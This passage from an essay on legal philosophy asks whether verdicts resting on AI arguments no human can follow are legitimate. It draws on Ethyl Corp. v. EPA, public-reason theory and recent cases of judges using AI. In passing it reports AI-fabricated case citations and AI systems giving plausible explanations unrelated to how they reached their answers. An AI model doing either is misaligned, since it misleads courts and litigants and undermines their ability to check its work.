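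Danaher's first premise is easier to attack if it requires people to understand the reasons for themselves. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, describes the problem of algocracy as whether governments should rely on algorithms that neither they nor their subjects understand. Most citizens already don't understand the expert advice behind, say, limits on chemicals in drinking water, but somebody does, and other experts can dispute it. Danaher calls such reliance on experts a compromise that we should overcome if we can. Most people still live with it, but it is tolerable because some expert understands the advice, and an AI argument that no expert can follow would remove that person.

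### What an AI-won verdict would need

Estlund's condition is less strict than Danaher's, because people need only be able to see that the procedure works, not understand each decision. In the patent case, the procedure is the whole trial, including the AI advocate, its opponent and the judge's checks, so evidence about how well such trials work would matter.

The trial must do better than a coin toss, and there is no guarantee that it will. Estlund points out that people can easily be worse than random if their errors are systematic. Suppose that in some kind of dispute only one side has a very persuasive advocate, and that this side is in the right half the time. If it wins 95% of the cases it deserves to win and 85% of those it deserves to lose, the court is right in only 55% of cases (half of 95% plus half of 15%). If the advocate became even better at persuading judges of bad arguments,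 the court's accuracy would fall closer to 50%. At 50%, Estlund's jailers and bailiffs would have no more reason to respect the verdict than the result of a coin toss.

The trial must also do better than the other procedures that qualified people could accept, such as a trial with human lawyers or one in which judges throw out arguments they cannot follow. It need not be the most accurate procedure of all. If a neutral AI judge made fewer mistakes but some qualified citizens reasonably doubted this, Estlund would keep the less accurate trial. Volokh could ask him to explain that to the people wrongly imprisoned as a result. Estlund would answer that their jailers need a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, and that a track record only insiders can recognise doesn't provide one.

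So people who cannot check the arguments must be able to understand the evidence. Someone who could not follow any step of the patent argument can understand a report that examiners planted errors in 500 arguments and courts caught 460 of them. The result would persuade few people if the company that sold the AI advocate had chosen the errors. It would be better if critics of the system chose them and the examiners included arguments designed to deceive, because ordinary slips are probably easier to catch.

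David Enoch complained that Estlund says little in favour of the acceptability requirement and never explains in general which views are qualified. Estlund accepts both points, but replies that one can recognise particular cases without a general theory. The missing theory matters here because a loser could read the test results and still reject any verdict won by an argument that no human understands. If her view is qualified, no verdict an AI wins with such an argument can be legitimate, however good the record. If it isn't, the acceptability requirement adds little to a demand for published accuracy figures.

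Estlund's treatment of the educated voters supports the losing party, because he held that a suspicion of hidden bias could defeat their claim even when nobody could identify the bias. Yuval Eylon asked why the same suspicion does not defeat majority rule, since majorities can share biases too. Estlund replied partly that oppressed minorities have often won allies under majority rule, and partly that his theory assumes voters who aim at the common good. Neither reply yet works for AI advocates, which have no comparable history and aim to win. Human barristers also aim to win, but a judge who can follow their arguments can correct for this.

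## Judges reviewing science they cannot follow: Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

American judges had to decide what to do about arguments they could not follow long before anyone worried about AI advocates. Federal agencies make rules about air pollution, nuclear waste and car safety, and companies that dislike the rules challenge them in court. The judges who hear these cases rarely have scientific training. In 1976, two judges who had voted the same way in a case about leaded petrol published opposing views on what a judge without that training should do.

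### Lead in petrol

Refiners began adding lead compounds to petrol in 1923, which made more efficient engines possible. By the mid-1970s about 90% of American petrol contained lead, and car exhausts produced about 90% of the lead in the air. In 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973, after nearly three years of drafts, hearings and public comments, the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead in stages to an average of half a gram per gallon.

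The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, challenged the rule together with other manufacturers and refiners. In December 1974 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set the rule aside by two votes to one. The full court of nine then reheard the case and restored the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The opinions run to more than a hundred pages.

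The companies argued that the EPA needed proof that lead from exhausts was actually harming people. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, replied that a town can be in danger from a hurricane and still escape unscathed, so a law about danger lets the agency act before any harm occurs. The judges could uphold the rule without agreeing with the EPA, because courts could overturn a rule of this kind only if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which Wright took to mean that it had no rational basis in the evidence. The record was over 10,000 pages long, and Wright admitted that one could find support in it for almost any conclusion, so the court might also have upheld a decision not to regulate lead.

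### What the judges had to weigh

Everyone accepted that lead is poisonous in large amounts and that people breathe some of it in. They disputed how much of the lead in people's blood came from cars, because most people get more lead from food, and some children eat flakes of old paint. The EPA relied on a calculation, surveys and laboratory experiments.

The calculation began with a man in an earlier experiment who had swallowed 600 micrograms of lead a day. His blood lead rose to 40 micrograms per 100 grams, which the EPA treated as a warning level. Adults absorb about a tenth of the lead they swallow, so he was absorbing about 60 micrograms a day. An ordinary adult absorbs 20 to 30 micrograms from food, and someone at the top of that range would need another 30 from the air to match him. The EPA supposed that a "standard" man breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day and absorbs 30% of the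 lead in it. In parts of several large cities the air contained 5 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, so he would absorb

20 × 5 × 0.3 = 30 micrograms a day.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The EPA also tried a breathing rate of 15 cubic metres and an absorption rate of 17%, which together give less than 13 micrograms.

The main survey covered seven cities and had mixed results. New Yorkers breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less in their blood. Within each metropolitan area, though, people in the city had more lead in their blood than people in the suburbs. The EPA gave more weight to the second finding, reasoning that people in one area eat roughly the same food. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who dissented, objected that rich and poor people in the same city eat differently. The majority answered in a footnote that lead gets into food mainly from the soil, so where food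 was grown may matter more than its price. Wright wrote that the judges were not trying to assume a scientific role, but they appear to have done so here.

In the most careful experiment, researchers kept a man in a sealed medical unit for 160 days and put traceable forms of lead in his food, so that they could distinguish the lead he ate from the lead he inhaled. The air contained 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. He absorbed about 15 micrograms a day from it, which made up 28% of the lead in his blood. If he breathed 20 cubic metres a day, he absorbed about 37% of the lead he inhaled, so the EPA's assumption of 30% was not excessive. The companies pointed out that the researchers had studied only two people and that the results for the second were preliminary.

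The EPA also suspected that small children were swallowing dust contaminated by exhaust. An Ethyl scientist had tested the faeces of eight children for a form of lead more common in airborne dust than in paint, and found no more of it than in other children. The EPA replied that the study had not measured how much of this lead the children got from food or air. Another study, in Newark, found more lead in the blood of children who lived within 100 feet of a busy road.

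When the studies conflicted, the judges also looked at who found the EPA's case convincing. Wilkey quoted officials from the White House science office and the departments of health, commerce and the interior, all of whom had found it weak. Wright answered that a later health secretary had endorsed the rule, that the commerce and interior departments represented other interests, and that independent commenters had favoured the rule by about two to one. English judges do something similar when they prefer the more objective of two experts.

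### Bazelon: let the experts criticise it

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result, but he thought judges did little good by weighing the studies themselves. A judge can sensibly ask whether a rule about who may own television stations is rational, but Bazelon called the review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" "dangerously unreliable".

Judge Bazelon argued that judges with opposing views will each find a simple, plausible reason to prefer the studies that suit them. He thought the panel had done this when it threw out the rule. The full court was then tempted to respond in the same way, which took a great deal of time and made the judges policymakers again. The majority quoted his warning to counter Wilkey's point about diet, in the same footnote where it offered its own theory about soil.

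Bazelon wanted courts to focus on how the agency reached its decision. He thought the agency should publish its evidence and reasoning in a form that scientists and the public could challenge. Good procedures would prevent some mistakes before anyone sued and give judges a clearer record if someone did. He criticised the EPA because its files did not clearly show when each study had arrived and when the public could comment on it. He would normally have sent the case back for that reason, but the court itself had given the EPA only 30 days to finish the rule.

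He thought judges should be more reluctant to overturn a technical decision the less they understood the evidence, but he did not say they could never find one irrational.

### Leventhal: learn enough to check

Judge Harold Leventhal joined the majority opinion without reservation and added a statement only to answer Bazelon. He read Bazelon as telling judges to give up all review of substance whenever they could not understand the subject. If Bazelon did not mean that, Leventhal could not see what Bazelon's opinion added.

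Leventhal's main argument was that courts have let Congress give agencies broad powers to make binding rules because judges check that agencies stay within the law and do not act irrationally. If judges stopped checking, that reason would no longer hold, but agencies would still appear to have a court's approval. Leventhal thought it better to have no judicial review than "a charade that gives the imprimatur without the substance".

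Judge Leventhal agreed that judges start out ignorant, but said they already learn what they need about economics and psychology. They have to learn more when they decide a case afresh, such as whether a patented invention was obvious, than when they review an agency. If the difficulty became too great, he said, Congress could set up specialist courts, as it later did for patent appeals in 1982. Under the standard he summed up as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no," a judge needs only enough background to see whether the agency's reasoning holds together, and must uphold a rational decision even if the judge would have decided differently.

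The two also disagreed about why the panel had gone wrong. Bazelon thought its 73-page opinion showed what happens when judges without scientific training weigh studies. Leventhal thought the panel had understood the science well enough but had asked the wrong question, which was whether it agreed with the EPA.

Bazelon and Leventhal were closer in practice than they sound, since Bazelon allowed some review and Leventhal wanted only a modest amount. They disagree about what a judge should do after studying the evidence and still not understanding it. Bazelon would have the judge rely on the quality of the process, and so on the experts who took part in it. Leventhal would have the judge keep studying or admit that no review has taken place. Leventhal's strongest point is that good procedure does not remove the need to understand the science, because someone has to decide whether the agency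 answered its critics, and an agency can write a long reply that avoids the objection. Bazelon's strongest point is that a little learning can make judges overconfident, and the footnote about soil suggests that this happened even to the cautious majority.

Americans' blood lead fell sharply in the following years as they used less leaded petrol, so the EPA's concern was well founded. This doesn't settle the dispute between the two judges, because both had voted to uphold the rule.

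### What the Supreme Court did with the dispute

The Supreme Court soon rejected the more ambitious half of Bazelon's approach. In a case about nuclear waste, Bazelon had written an opinion faulting the government's nuclear regulator for giving critics too little opportunity to test its evidence. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978) the justices reversed that decision and held that judges generally may not make agencies follow procedures beyond those the law already requires. Agencies still have to announce a proposed rule, take comments and explain the result, but a judge may not order cross-examination just because the science is difficult. That left judges with Leventhal's method, reviewing the agency's reasoning, as their main check.

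Five years later the Court used that method in *State Farm* (1983). The government had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected carmakers to install automatic belts that people would detach. The Court found this reasoning inadequate because the agency had not explained why it did not require airbags instead, an omission that judges could notice without engineering training. *State Farm* shows that Leventhal's approach can work, but it works best on omissions like this one, because generalists are better at seeing that an agency has ignored an obvious alternative than at finding a mistake inside a model.

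In the same month, the nuclear waste rule returned to the Court in *Baltimore Gas* (1983). The justices upheld the regulator's assumption that permanent storage of the waste would have no significant effect on the environment, and held that courts should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. This is Bazelon's restraint without the extra procedures he thought would make it safe. Nobody has been able to check the prediction against experience, because the United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel from its power stations.

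In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court extended deference to questions of law, holding that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the opinion, reportedly told his colleagues, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) treats this remark as an admission that modern government had become too complex for the courts to oversee.

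*Loper Bright* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If *Ethyl* came up today, the judges could not defer, as the 1976 majority did, to the EPA's view that "will endanger" covers a significant risk of harm. But they would still defer to the agency's findings about blood and air. *Loper Bright* is closer to Leventhal's confidence in judges than to Bazelon's doubts, although it concerns law and not science. Law and science are hard to separate when the words of a statute are technical. Caputo objects that moving a technical question from an agency to a court makes it no easier and gives it to people less equipped to answer it.

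In *Seven County* (2025), by contrast, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope of an environmental study. The D.C. Circuit had found the government's study of a planned Utah railway, which would carry crude oil, too narrow, and the Supreme Court disagreed. Here again the Court adopted Bazelon's restraint but showed little sympathy for his faith in procedure, complaining that litigants had turned a purely procedural law into a means of delay.

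They had some reason to complain. Caputo reports that the EPA's recent revision of a single number, its limit on fine particles in the air, took three years and drew 700,000 comments. The published explanation ran to 200 pages. Agencies facing that many comments pay most attention to those that seem likely to lead to lawsuits, and they write their replies with judges in mind. Bazelon had hoped that open procedures would expose decisions to scientists and the public. They do to some extent, but companies with lawyers and consultants use them most.

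Caputo suggests that the Court's recent decisions share the aim of making government simple enough for outsiders to understand. On this account, the justices took power back from agencies in *Loper Bright* because *Chevron* made government harder to oversee, and deferred to an agency in *Seven County* because deference reduced paperwork. The theory fits both cases, but it is rather flexible, since one can describe almost any ruling as simplifying something.

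In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal by the President. The majority reasoned that voters can more easily see whom to blame if one President is responsible for everything. That reasoning favours neither Bazelon nor Leventhal, because knowing who is responsible for a decision about lead does not help anyone judge whether the science is right. But if a President can dismiss officials for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, judges have less reason to assume that the conclusion came from expertise, and more reason to check it. This applies to *Ethyl* too, because the EPA's head never had such protection.

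### The two approaches and the patent case

The judges in *Ethyl* had an easier task than the judge in the patent case. They struggled to weigh conflicting studies, but any of them could have explained the standard man or the experiment in the medical unit to a friend. They were also reviewing a decision that specialists had already made, so a confused judge could leave it in place. The patent judge has to make the decision herself. If the AI advocate is attacking the patent, she could defer to the patent office that granted it, but its examiners never considered the 4,000 steps in the advocate's argument.

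Leventhal would tell her to study. If she lacks background, a few weeks with a textbook and a neutral adviser might let her follow the argument. But study may not help if the trouble is the argument's length and strangeness. Leventhal assumed that a judge who made the effort would understand enough. If she still doesn't, his remark about charades counts against ruling for the AI advocate and calling the result a reasoned judgment. He would presumably want her to say openly that she could not follow the argument, and perhaps to hold that the advocate's side had not proved its case.

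Bazelon would tell her not to rely on her own impression of the steps. She could order the winning side to publish its argument and data early, invite engineers and rival companies to attack them, and require an answer to each objection. Something like this improved the lead rule. The EPA first claimed that a particular level of lead in the air was dangerous. After public criticism, it claimed instead that exhausts add to the lead people get from elsewhere. The critics included scientists from other departments and from Ethyl, who knew enough to say what was wrong.

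An invitation to criticise is worth little if nobody is able to accept it. Suppose that 30% of arguments like the AI advocate's contain a fatal flaw, and that engineers would find a flaw nine times in ten. If they report nothing, the chance that the argument is flawed falls from 30% to about 4%, since

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04.

If they would find a flaw only one time in ten, their silence reduces the chance that a flaw exists only to about 28%. The judge cannot tell from their silence how good they are at finding errors in arguments of this kind, and needs separate evidence of that.

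Bazelon's approach can work even when the judge does not understand the argument, as long as some other people do. In 1976 that was a safe assumption. If no engineer can follow the argument either, both approaches fail for much the same reason.

### Could AI help the judge?

Caputo thinks that AI could help with the original problem, that generalists oversee decisions made by specialists, by making those decisions easier to understand. A judge or law clerk could ask an AI system with access to the whole record which assumptions the agency's conclusion depends on, and get answers with page references. In *Ethyl*, such a system could have shown the judges that the EPA's own figures for the lead a city dweller absorbs from the air ranged from under 13 to 37 micrograms, and they could then have asked why the agency preferred 30. A good clerk with a calculator could have found this too, but could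 not have checked every assumption in a 10,000-page record.

This kind of help fits Leventhal's approach because it leaves the judge understanding more. Caputo also thinks AI could show where an agency's scientific conclusion contains a value choice. The EPA's warning level was partly such a choice. The agency called it "prudent" and said it was not a sharp line between health and disease. A judge who knows which parts of a decision are value choices can leave them to officials without pretending that they follow from the science.

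Most of Caputo's proposals concern agencies that use AI to make their own decisions. By spring 2026 federal agencies had reported more than 3,600 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo would require an agency to keep a file on each important system, recording how the agency had tested it, how accurate it was for different groups of people and what had changed since. Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if independent auditors had confirmed that the agency met the standard. Challengers could still win by pointing to a specific flaw. This is a modern version of Bazelon's approach, with judges checking the process and specialists checking the substance. Since *Vermont Yankee* prevents judges from inventing such requirements, Congress or the executive would probably have to adopt them.

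The plan may only move the trust elsewhere, since judges would rely on auditors, and the auditors on tests of the AI system. Caputo accepts that it relocates complexity instead of removing it, and lists several ways it could fail. The system may give a plausible explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer, officials may approve whatever it recommends, and its supplier may refuse to reveal how it works. An agency could also slant an explanatory tool towards its own proposal without including any false statement. A summary of the *Ethyl* record that left out New York and Philadelphia, for example, would have been accurate but badly misleading.

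Caputo replies that people can test this chain of trust against results, which they cannot easily do with the private reasoning of human officials. Caputo also says the plan will have failed if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the files will then be one more layer of paperwork. The reply is persuasive for disability claims, where an agency decides so many similar cases that auditors can estimate its error rate. It is weaker for one-time decisions whose effects take years to appear, such as the one about lead and those in many patent suits.

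Whether the judge has merely moved her trust to another system depends on what she can do after using it. Suppose an AI assistant shows her that 3,900 of the 4,000 steps are routine and that the case depends on whether an older device cooled its liquid in the same way. She can read the remaining hundred steps, question the engineers about the device and explain her ruling to the loser. She still relies on the assistant to sort the steps correctly, but the other side can dispute how it sorted them. If the assistant reports that all 4,000 steps are sound and she cannot see why, she depends on two systems she does not understand. The second opinion adds little if both systems learned from similar data and tend to make the same mistakes.

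## Judgments written with AI and reasons citizens can follow

An AI system that can sort a judge's evidence can also write her judgment. Althouse, in *My law clerks would be wasting 30, 45 minutes, an hour* (2026), quotes a Washington Post report that more than 60% of the judges in one survey had used AI in their work by April 2026, and asks what the survey counted as use. Some uses are modest. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses AI to instantly produce a chronology of events that would take a law clerk up to an hour. Other judges may have let AI do much more, and in 2026 several courts had to decide how much was acceptable.

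### A case that does not exist

In November 2025 a divorced father asked the High Court in Johannesburg to let him move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge, a practising lawyer sitting temporarily, refused, then ordered that the children stay where they were while the father tried to appeal. His judgment on that order relied in five paragraphs on a nonexistent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*. Elsewhere he gave a real case the reference number of an unrelated one, and added a sentence from one judgment to a quotation from another. Lawyers for both sides agreed on a list of eleven such errors, none of which came from counsel.

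In *FJL v TGO* (2026), three judges of the High Court of South Africa dismissed the father's urgent appeal. Two thought the order was right and declined to discuss AI. Judge Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe*. She made no finding on this because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to explain himself.

Opperman argued that law must be verifiable, so that other people can find and check it. Like the Strasbourg judges in *Taxquet*, she saw reasons as a guard against arbitrary decisions. She concluded that "judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent". She would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute if she had been able to find that the true decision-maker was a machine. She found that courts in Britain, Canada, Australia and the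 United States generally accept AI as an assistant for research, summaries or drafting if the judge checks the output. She found no reported case in which a judge had handed the decision itself to AI.

Opperman also had to decide what to do with a correct order that rested partly on invented law. A few weeks earlier, the Supreme Court of India had held that a decision relying on fake AI-generated precedents is no decision at all, even if the fakes did not affect the result. Opperman quoted that ruling but did not follow it. She reconsidered the question using real authorities, reached the same result, and held that the acting judge had a case of professional misconduct to answer.

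Her approach seems better than either alternative. If only the result mattered, the father would have had no complaint, but nobody could say the result was right until someone had given sound reasons for it. The Indian rule would deter careless judges more strongly, but in this case it would have made the mother litigate again, with her children's school in doubt, over an error that didn't affect the result.

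### Who decided?

A similar case arose in Quebec in March 2026, when the newspaper La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited case law that did not exist. By September all levels of the province's courts had adopted joint guidelines, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, or to find information in sources they specify. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess credibility, choose the outcome or draft the parts of a judgment that cover these matters. Under the guidelines, "no error can be attributed to the tool used", so the judge is responsible for every mistake.

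Some of the courts' reasons for these limits are practical, such as the lack of a secure tool approved for judges, and could disappear within a year or two. Others would apply even to perfect software, because the courts think AI has no judgment or conscience and cannot be held to account.

The guidelines cover only judges' own use of AI. The judge in the patent case may never have used AI herself, but she took her reasons from the winning argument, which a party's AI advocate wrote. She could therefore obey every rule in Quebec and still sign a judgment whose reasoning no person had worked out.

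An American ruling shows that the law may give little weight to how a judge reached a decision. A litigant sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI, with no human thought, to decide his case. He argued that such a ruling is not a judicial act, so judges' usual immunity from lawsuits should not protect her. In August 2026 the federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit, holding that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the state judge was immune even if the accusation was true. Volokh, writing for Reason, noted that litigants can still raise the objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. Judges are immune even when they act maliciously, so the decision does not endorse rulings made by AI. But a ruling can evidently count as a judge's act for the purpose of immunity while failing Opperman's test for another legal purpose.

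The American law professor Lawrence Lessig is more welcoming. In *Against AI-shaming* (2026), published in November, he observed that important people constantly use others to write for them and that everybody knows it. He argued, in a passage quoted in Willison's *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (2026), that if we are going to shame ordinary people for using AI, we should shame the powerful for using staff. *Against AI-shaming v2* (2026), published in December, extended this defence to judges who write opinions with AI. The comparison with staff suits judges well, since many already sign opinions their clerks drafted.

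In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026), Milo recalls a South African arbitration in 1999 in which, as a trainee, he wrote the first draft of the award, following the arbitrator's views. The losing company tried to have the award overturned when it found out, but the country's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it. The court said that an assistant may draft, and that the question is whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment. On this test, a judge who decides a case and then has AI write up her reasons is in the same position as one with a good clerk. A judge who asks the software who should win and signs the answer fails the test, as she would if she had asked the clerk.

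### Public reason

Opperman's demand that other people be able to check a judgment resembles a more general idea in political philosophy called public reason, which requires officials to justify coercive decisions by considerations that reasonable citizens could accept. Its best-known defender is Rawls, who thought that free people would always disagree about religion and the meaning of life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he asked how they could still live under one set of laws that some of them dislike.

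His answer was the liberal principle of legitimacy, which says that the state uses its power properly only when it acts under a constitution whose essential parts all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse in the light of principles acceptable to their common human reason. Estlund's acceptability requirement descends from this principle. The principle applies to the constitution's essentials and not to each verdict, so the father in Johannesburg need not endorse the order about the school, as long as he could reasonably endorse a system of impartial courts that apply public laws.

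Rawls called a supreme court the exemplar of public reason. Citizens and legislators may often vote according to their religion or wider moral views, at least when no basic right is at stake, but judges must justify every decision by the constitution, the statutes and the precedents, never by their own faith or personal morality. A court is therefore the only branch of government that works with public reasons alone, and citizens can learn from its opinions what such reasons look like.

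Rawls also limited the kind of knowledge these reasons may draw on. When basic rights are at stake, he said, people should rely on common sense, generally accepted beliefs and uncontroversial results of science, not on elaborate and disputed theories such as general equilibrium in economics, which describes how all the markets in an economy fit together. As far as possible, people should be able to see the grounds of their basic rights for themselves.

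Thousands of economists understand general equilibrium, so Rawls was asking for more than an argument that some experts can follow. People who stay silent because they cannot assess an argument have not accepted it, so an AI advocate could not meet Rawls's standard by replying that nobody disputes its argument. A court that took away someone's vote on the basis of an argument people cannot assess would plainly violate his guidance. Patent suits rarely involve basic rights, so the guidance doesn't forbid a patent judge from using a difficult argument, but she still has to show that her ruling follows from patent law.

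The guidance could exclude good arguments because they look difficult. In 2017 the US Supreme Court heard *Gill v. Whitford*, a challenge to an electoral map that allegedly favoured one party. The challengers relied partly on the efficiency gap, which takes only simple arithmetic to calculate. One counts the votes each party wasted, meaning those cast for losing candidates or beyond what winners needed, and divides the difference by the total number of votes. Chief Justice John Roberts nonetheless described such measures as "sociological gobbledygook" and worried that ordinary people would suspect the Court of favouring a party. A judge's first impression is therefore weak evidence that the public could not follow an argument.

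### Intelligible, accessible and shared reasons

Philosophers disagree about how public a public reason must be. The philosopher Kevin Vallier has distinguished three standards, which a dispute over Sunday trading can illustrate:

- A reason is *intelligible* if other people can see why it counts as a reason for the person who gives it, by that person's own standards. "God commands rest on Sunday" is intelligible to an atheist.
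- It is *accessible* if people can see that it is justified by standards they have in common, even if they aren't persuaded. "Shop workers would be healthier with a fixed day off" is accessible, because everyone knows roughly what evidence would support it.
- It is *shared* if everyone accepts it as a good reason for themselves. "Nobody should have to work seven days a week" may come close.

The AI advocate's argument is hard to classify as accessible or inaccessible. An atheist can easily follow a religious reason but rejects the standard behind it. Everyone accepts the standards behind the 4,000 steps, which are those of logic, engineering and patent law, but no one can apply them from beginning to end. The argument is therefore accessible if a reason only has to use common standards, but not if people must also be able to apply them. The stricter reading makes more sense, because accessible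 reasons are meant to let people judge whether power over them is being used properly, and the loser cannot do that with standards nobody can apply.

The judge could instead cite a published record of how often such arguments turn out to be sound. That reason is accessible, and perhaps even shared. But it gives grounds to believe the patent is invalid without explaining what is wrong with it. That will satisfy those who think a judgment needs only to justify confidence in its result. Fuller and the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer help explain why it may not be enough.

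### What reasons do for the parties and for later cases

Fuller's view that litigants take part by offering proofs and arguments also limits the grounds on which a judge may decide. If those grounds lie entirely outside what the parties argued, the hearing was a sham. A judge's reasons will never match the parties' arguments perfectly, but judges should get as close as they can.

The *Lubbe* judgment is a clear example of what Fuller feared. Neither side had cited the case, so the father could not have answered it, and he could not have looked it up afterwards. The patent judge does better in one respect, because the loser received the 4,000 steps and could attack them. But suppose the loser objects to step 2,311 and the AI advocate answers with sixty more steps. If the judge cannot tell whether the answer meets the objection, she has heard the objection but cannot weigh it, so even a good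 argument could not change her mind on this point.

Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. A judge who gives one is therefore committed, at least provisionally, to deciding the same way in other cases that the reason covers.

In *FJL v TGO*, two judges made the same order for reasons that could lead to different results in later cases. South African law normally suspends an order while the loser seeks an appeal, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Judge Wright, who wrote for the majority, held that "exceptional" can mean sufficiently important to the children. Opperman disagreed, since children change schools every day. She found it exceptional that the father had stopped paying the fees and created the crisis himself. If the next father has honestly lost his job, the circumstances could still be exceptional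 under Wright's reasoning but might not be under Opperman's. Lawyers can advise him by comparing the two.

A judge who adopts the AI advocate's argument also commits herself to something, but she doesn't know what. Suppose a rival company wants to know whether its own patent on a similar cooling system is now in danger. The answer depends on which features of the case the 4,000 steps relied on, and only another AI system, not the judge or the company's lawyers, could work that out. The verdict might be correct and still be useless as law for people who want to know in advance what they may do.

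This objection does not depend on accuracy, so a good test record does not answer it. It is also limited, because many cases set no precedent. Most trials depend on who did what, and a reason such as "the witness was lying" commits the judge to very little.

### A simple reason for an argument that is not simple

A court might try to solve all these problems by asking the AI advocate for a summary. The AI condenses its 4,000 steps into two clear pages, and the judge adopts them as her reasons. The loser, the rival company and the newspapers can all follow them.

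The two-page summary may not contain the judge's actual reason for her ruling. The summary might be, for example, that any engineer would have combined two older devices to get the new one. If that claim is enough by itself to invalidate the patent, she can base her ruling on it and ignore the long argument. But if the two devices were hard to combine, and most of the 4,000 steps were needed to show that engineers would have done it anyway, the summary leaves out the reasoning her ruling depends on.

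A judge can test whether her summary of the winning argument contains her reasons by asking whether she would change her ruling if the loser refuted it. If she would, the summary contains her reasons. If she would keep the ruling because the long argument still stands, the loser can dispute the summary but cannot change the outcome by doing so. Rawls would also object to such a summary. In a later essay on public reason, he held that officials should sincerely believe that the reasons they offer are sufficient, and she cannot believe this of a summary if refuting it would not change her mind.

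Volokh is less troubled. He says an AI judge should give reasons that support its decision, but these need not describe the process that produced it. He thinks human judges are similar, since they often can't tell why they believed one witness over another and write an explanation they hope will persuade. This is probably true of many judgments about credibility, but it concerns only what caused the decision. A judge who doesn't know what caused her belief can still be willing to give it up when someone shows that her stated reasons are bad, and the losing party needs that willingness.

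Writing the reasons herself may also change a judge's mind. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when they find they can't justify the result they had in mind. An AI system makes this discovery less likely, because it can write a fluent opinion for either side. Volokh treats that as an advantage, since a judge who is unhappy with one draft can ask for the opposite one and compare them. The comparison would help a judge with an open mind, but one who already wanted a particular result would always get a good opinion for it.

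*Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (Re 2024) predicts that judicial writing will become easier to produce, livelier and less deliberative. It also predicts that judges will use AI-improved rhetoric to promote their own legitimacy, and that the public will grow more cynical to avoid being fooled. If Re is right, well-written reasons will eventually lose their effect on perceived legitimacy too, because readers will know that anyone can produce them for any result.

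### Persuading, predicting and judging

An AI judge would pass Volokh's blind test if its opinions persuaded a panel of retired judges as often as human judges' opinions do. The AI judge would decide a case by drafting the best opinion it could for each possible result, then choosing the result whose opinion was most likely to persuade.

Volokh argues that persuasion is the only available measure because people disagree about which legal answers are correct, and that in ordinary litigation, too, the side that fails to persuade the judge loses. But his rule favours results that are easy to defend. Suppose that the right result needs a difficult argument that would persuade six panellists out of ten, while the wrong one has a neat argument that would persuade eight. The AI judge chooses the wrong result and beats a conscientious human judge, who writes the difficult opinion and gets six votes.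 Volokh trusts retired judges to resist manipulation after decades of practice, and often they would, but a neat argument that is honestly mistaken would be harder for them to spot.

Volokh also compares two imaginary machines. Judge Hal is programmed with the rules of law and applies them. Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and selects one by comparing them with the precedents. If Robby's opinions seem more faithful to the rules than Hal's, Volokh would choose Robby and not care that it never followed a rule. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, goes further and imagines a new country in 2030 with human legislators and a language model, Judge.AI, as its judge. People could ask it for a ruling before they acted.

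Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) that predicting a judgment is not the same as judging for reasons. Suppose, for example, a court clerk has noticed that a certain judge nearly always finds for landlords. The clerk could forecast the result of each tenant's case without reading the file and be right nine times in ten. If the court issued the clerk's forecasts as judgments, each with a well-written opinion attached, even the tenants whose results were forecast correctly could complain that nobody had considered their cases.

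The example is persuasive because the clerk ignores the evidence. An AI judge might not ignore it, and testers can check. If its opinion gives a repair clause in the lease as the deciding reason, they can delete the clause, run the case again and see whether the ruling changes. They could do this thousands of times, which is impossible with a human judge, who remembers the first hearing. A system whose rulings changed when its stated reasons no longer applied, and stayed the same when irrelevant details changed, would be responding to reasons in the way that matters most to a tenant. Describing AI as a predictor also fits the patent case badly. The AI advocate produced an argument that no human judge would have written, so it was hardly predicting what one would write.

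Part of Afrouzi's objection survives the test, because some cases have no settled answer for a system to respond to. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) describes three sources of such cases: new circumstances that the law did not anticipate, standards too vague to settle which side the facts fall on, and values that have no common measure. Eric Alston and William Lehr think judges in these cases have to draw directly on contested human values. A judge who does this takes a position, and other people can criticise or overrule the judge or, in some countries, vote them out. Quebec's courts made a related point when they said that AI is not accountable. A legislature could make an official answerable for an AI judge's rulings, but an official who could not explain them would be answerable only in name.

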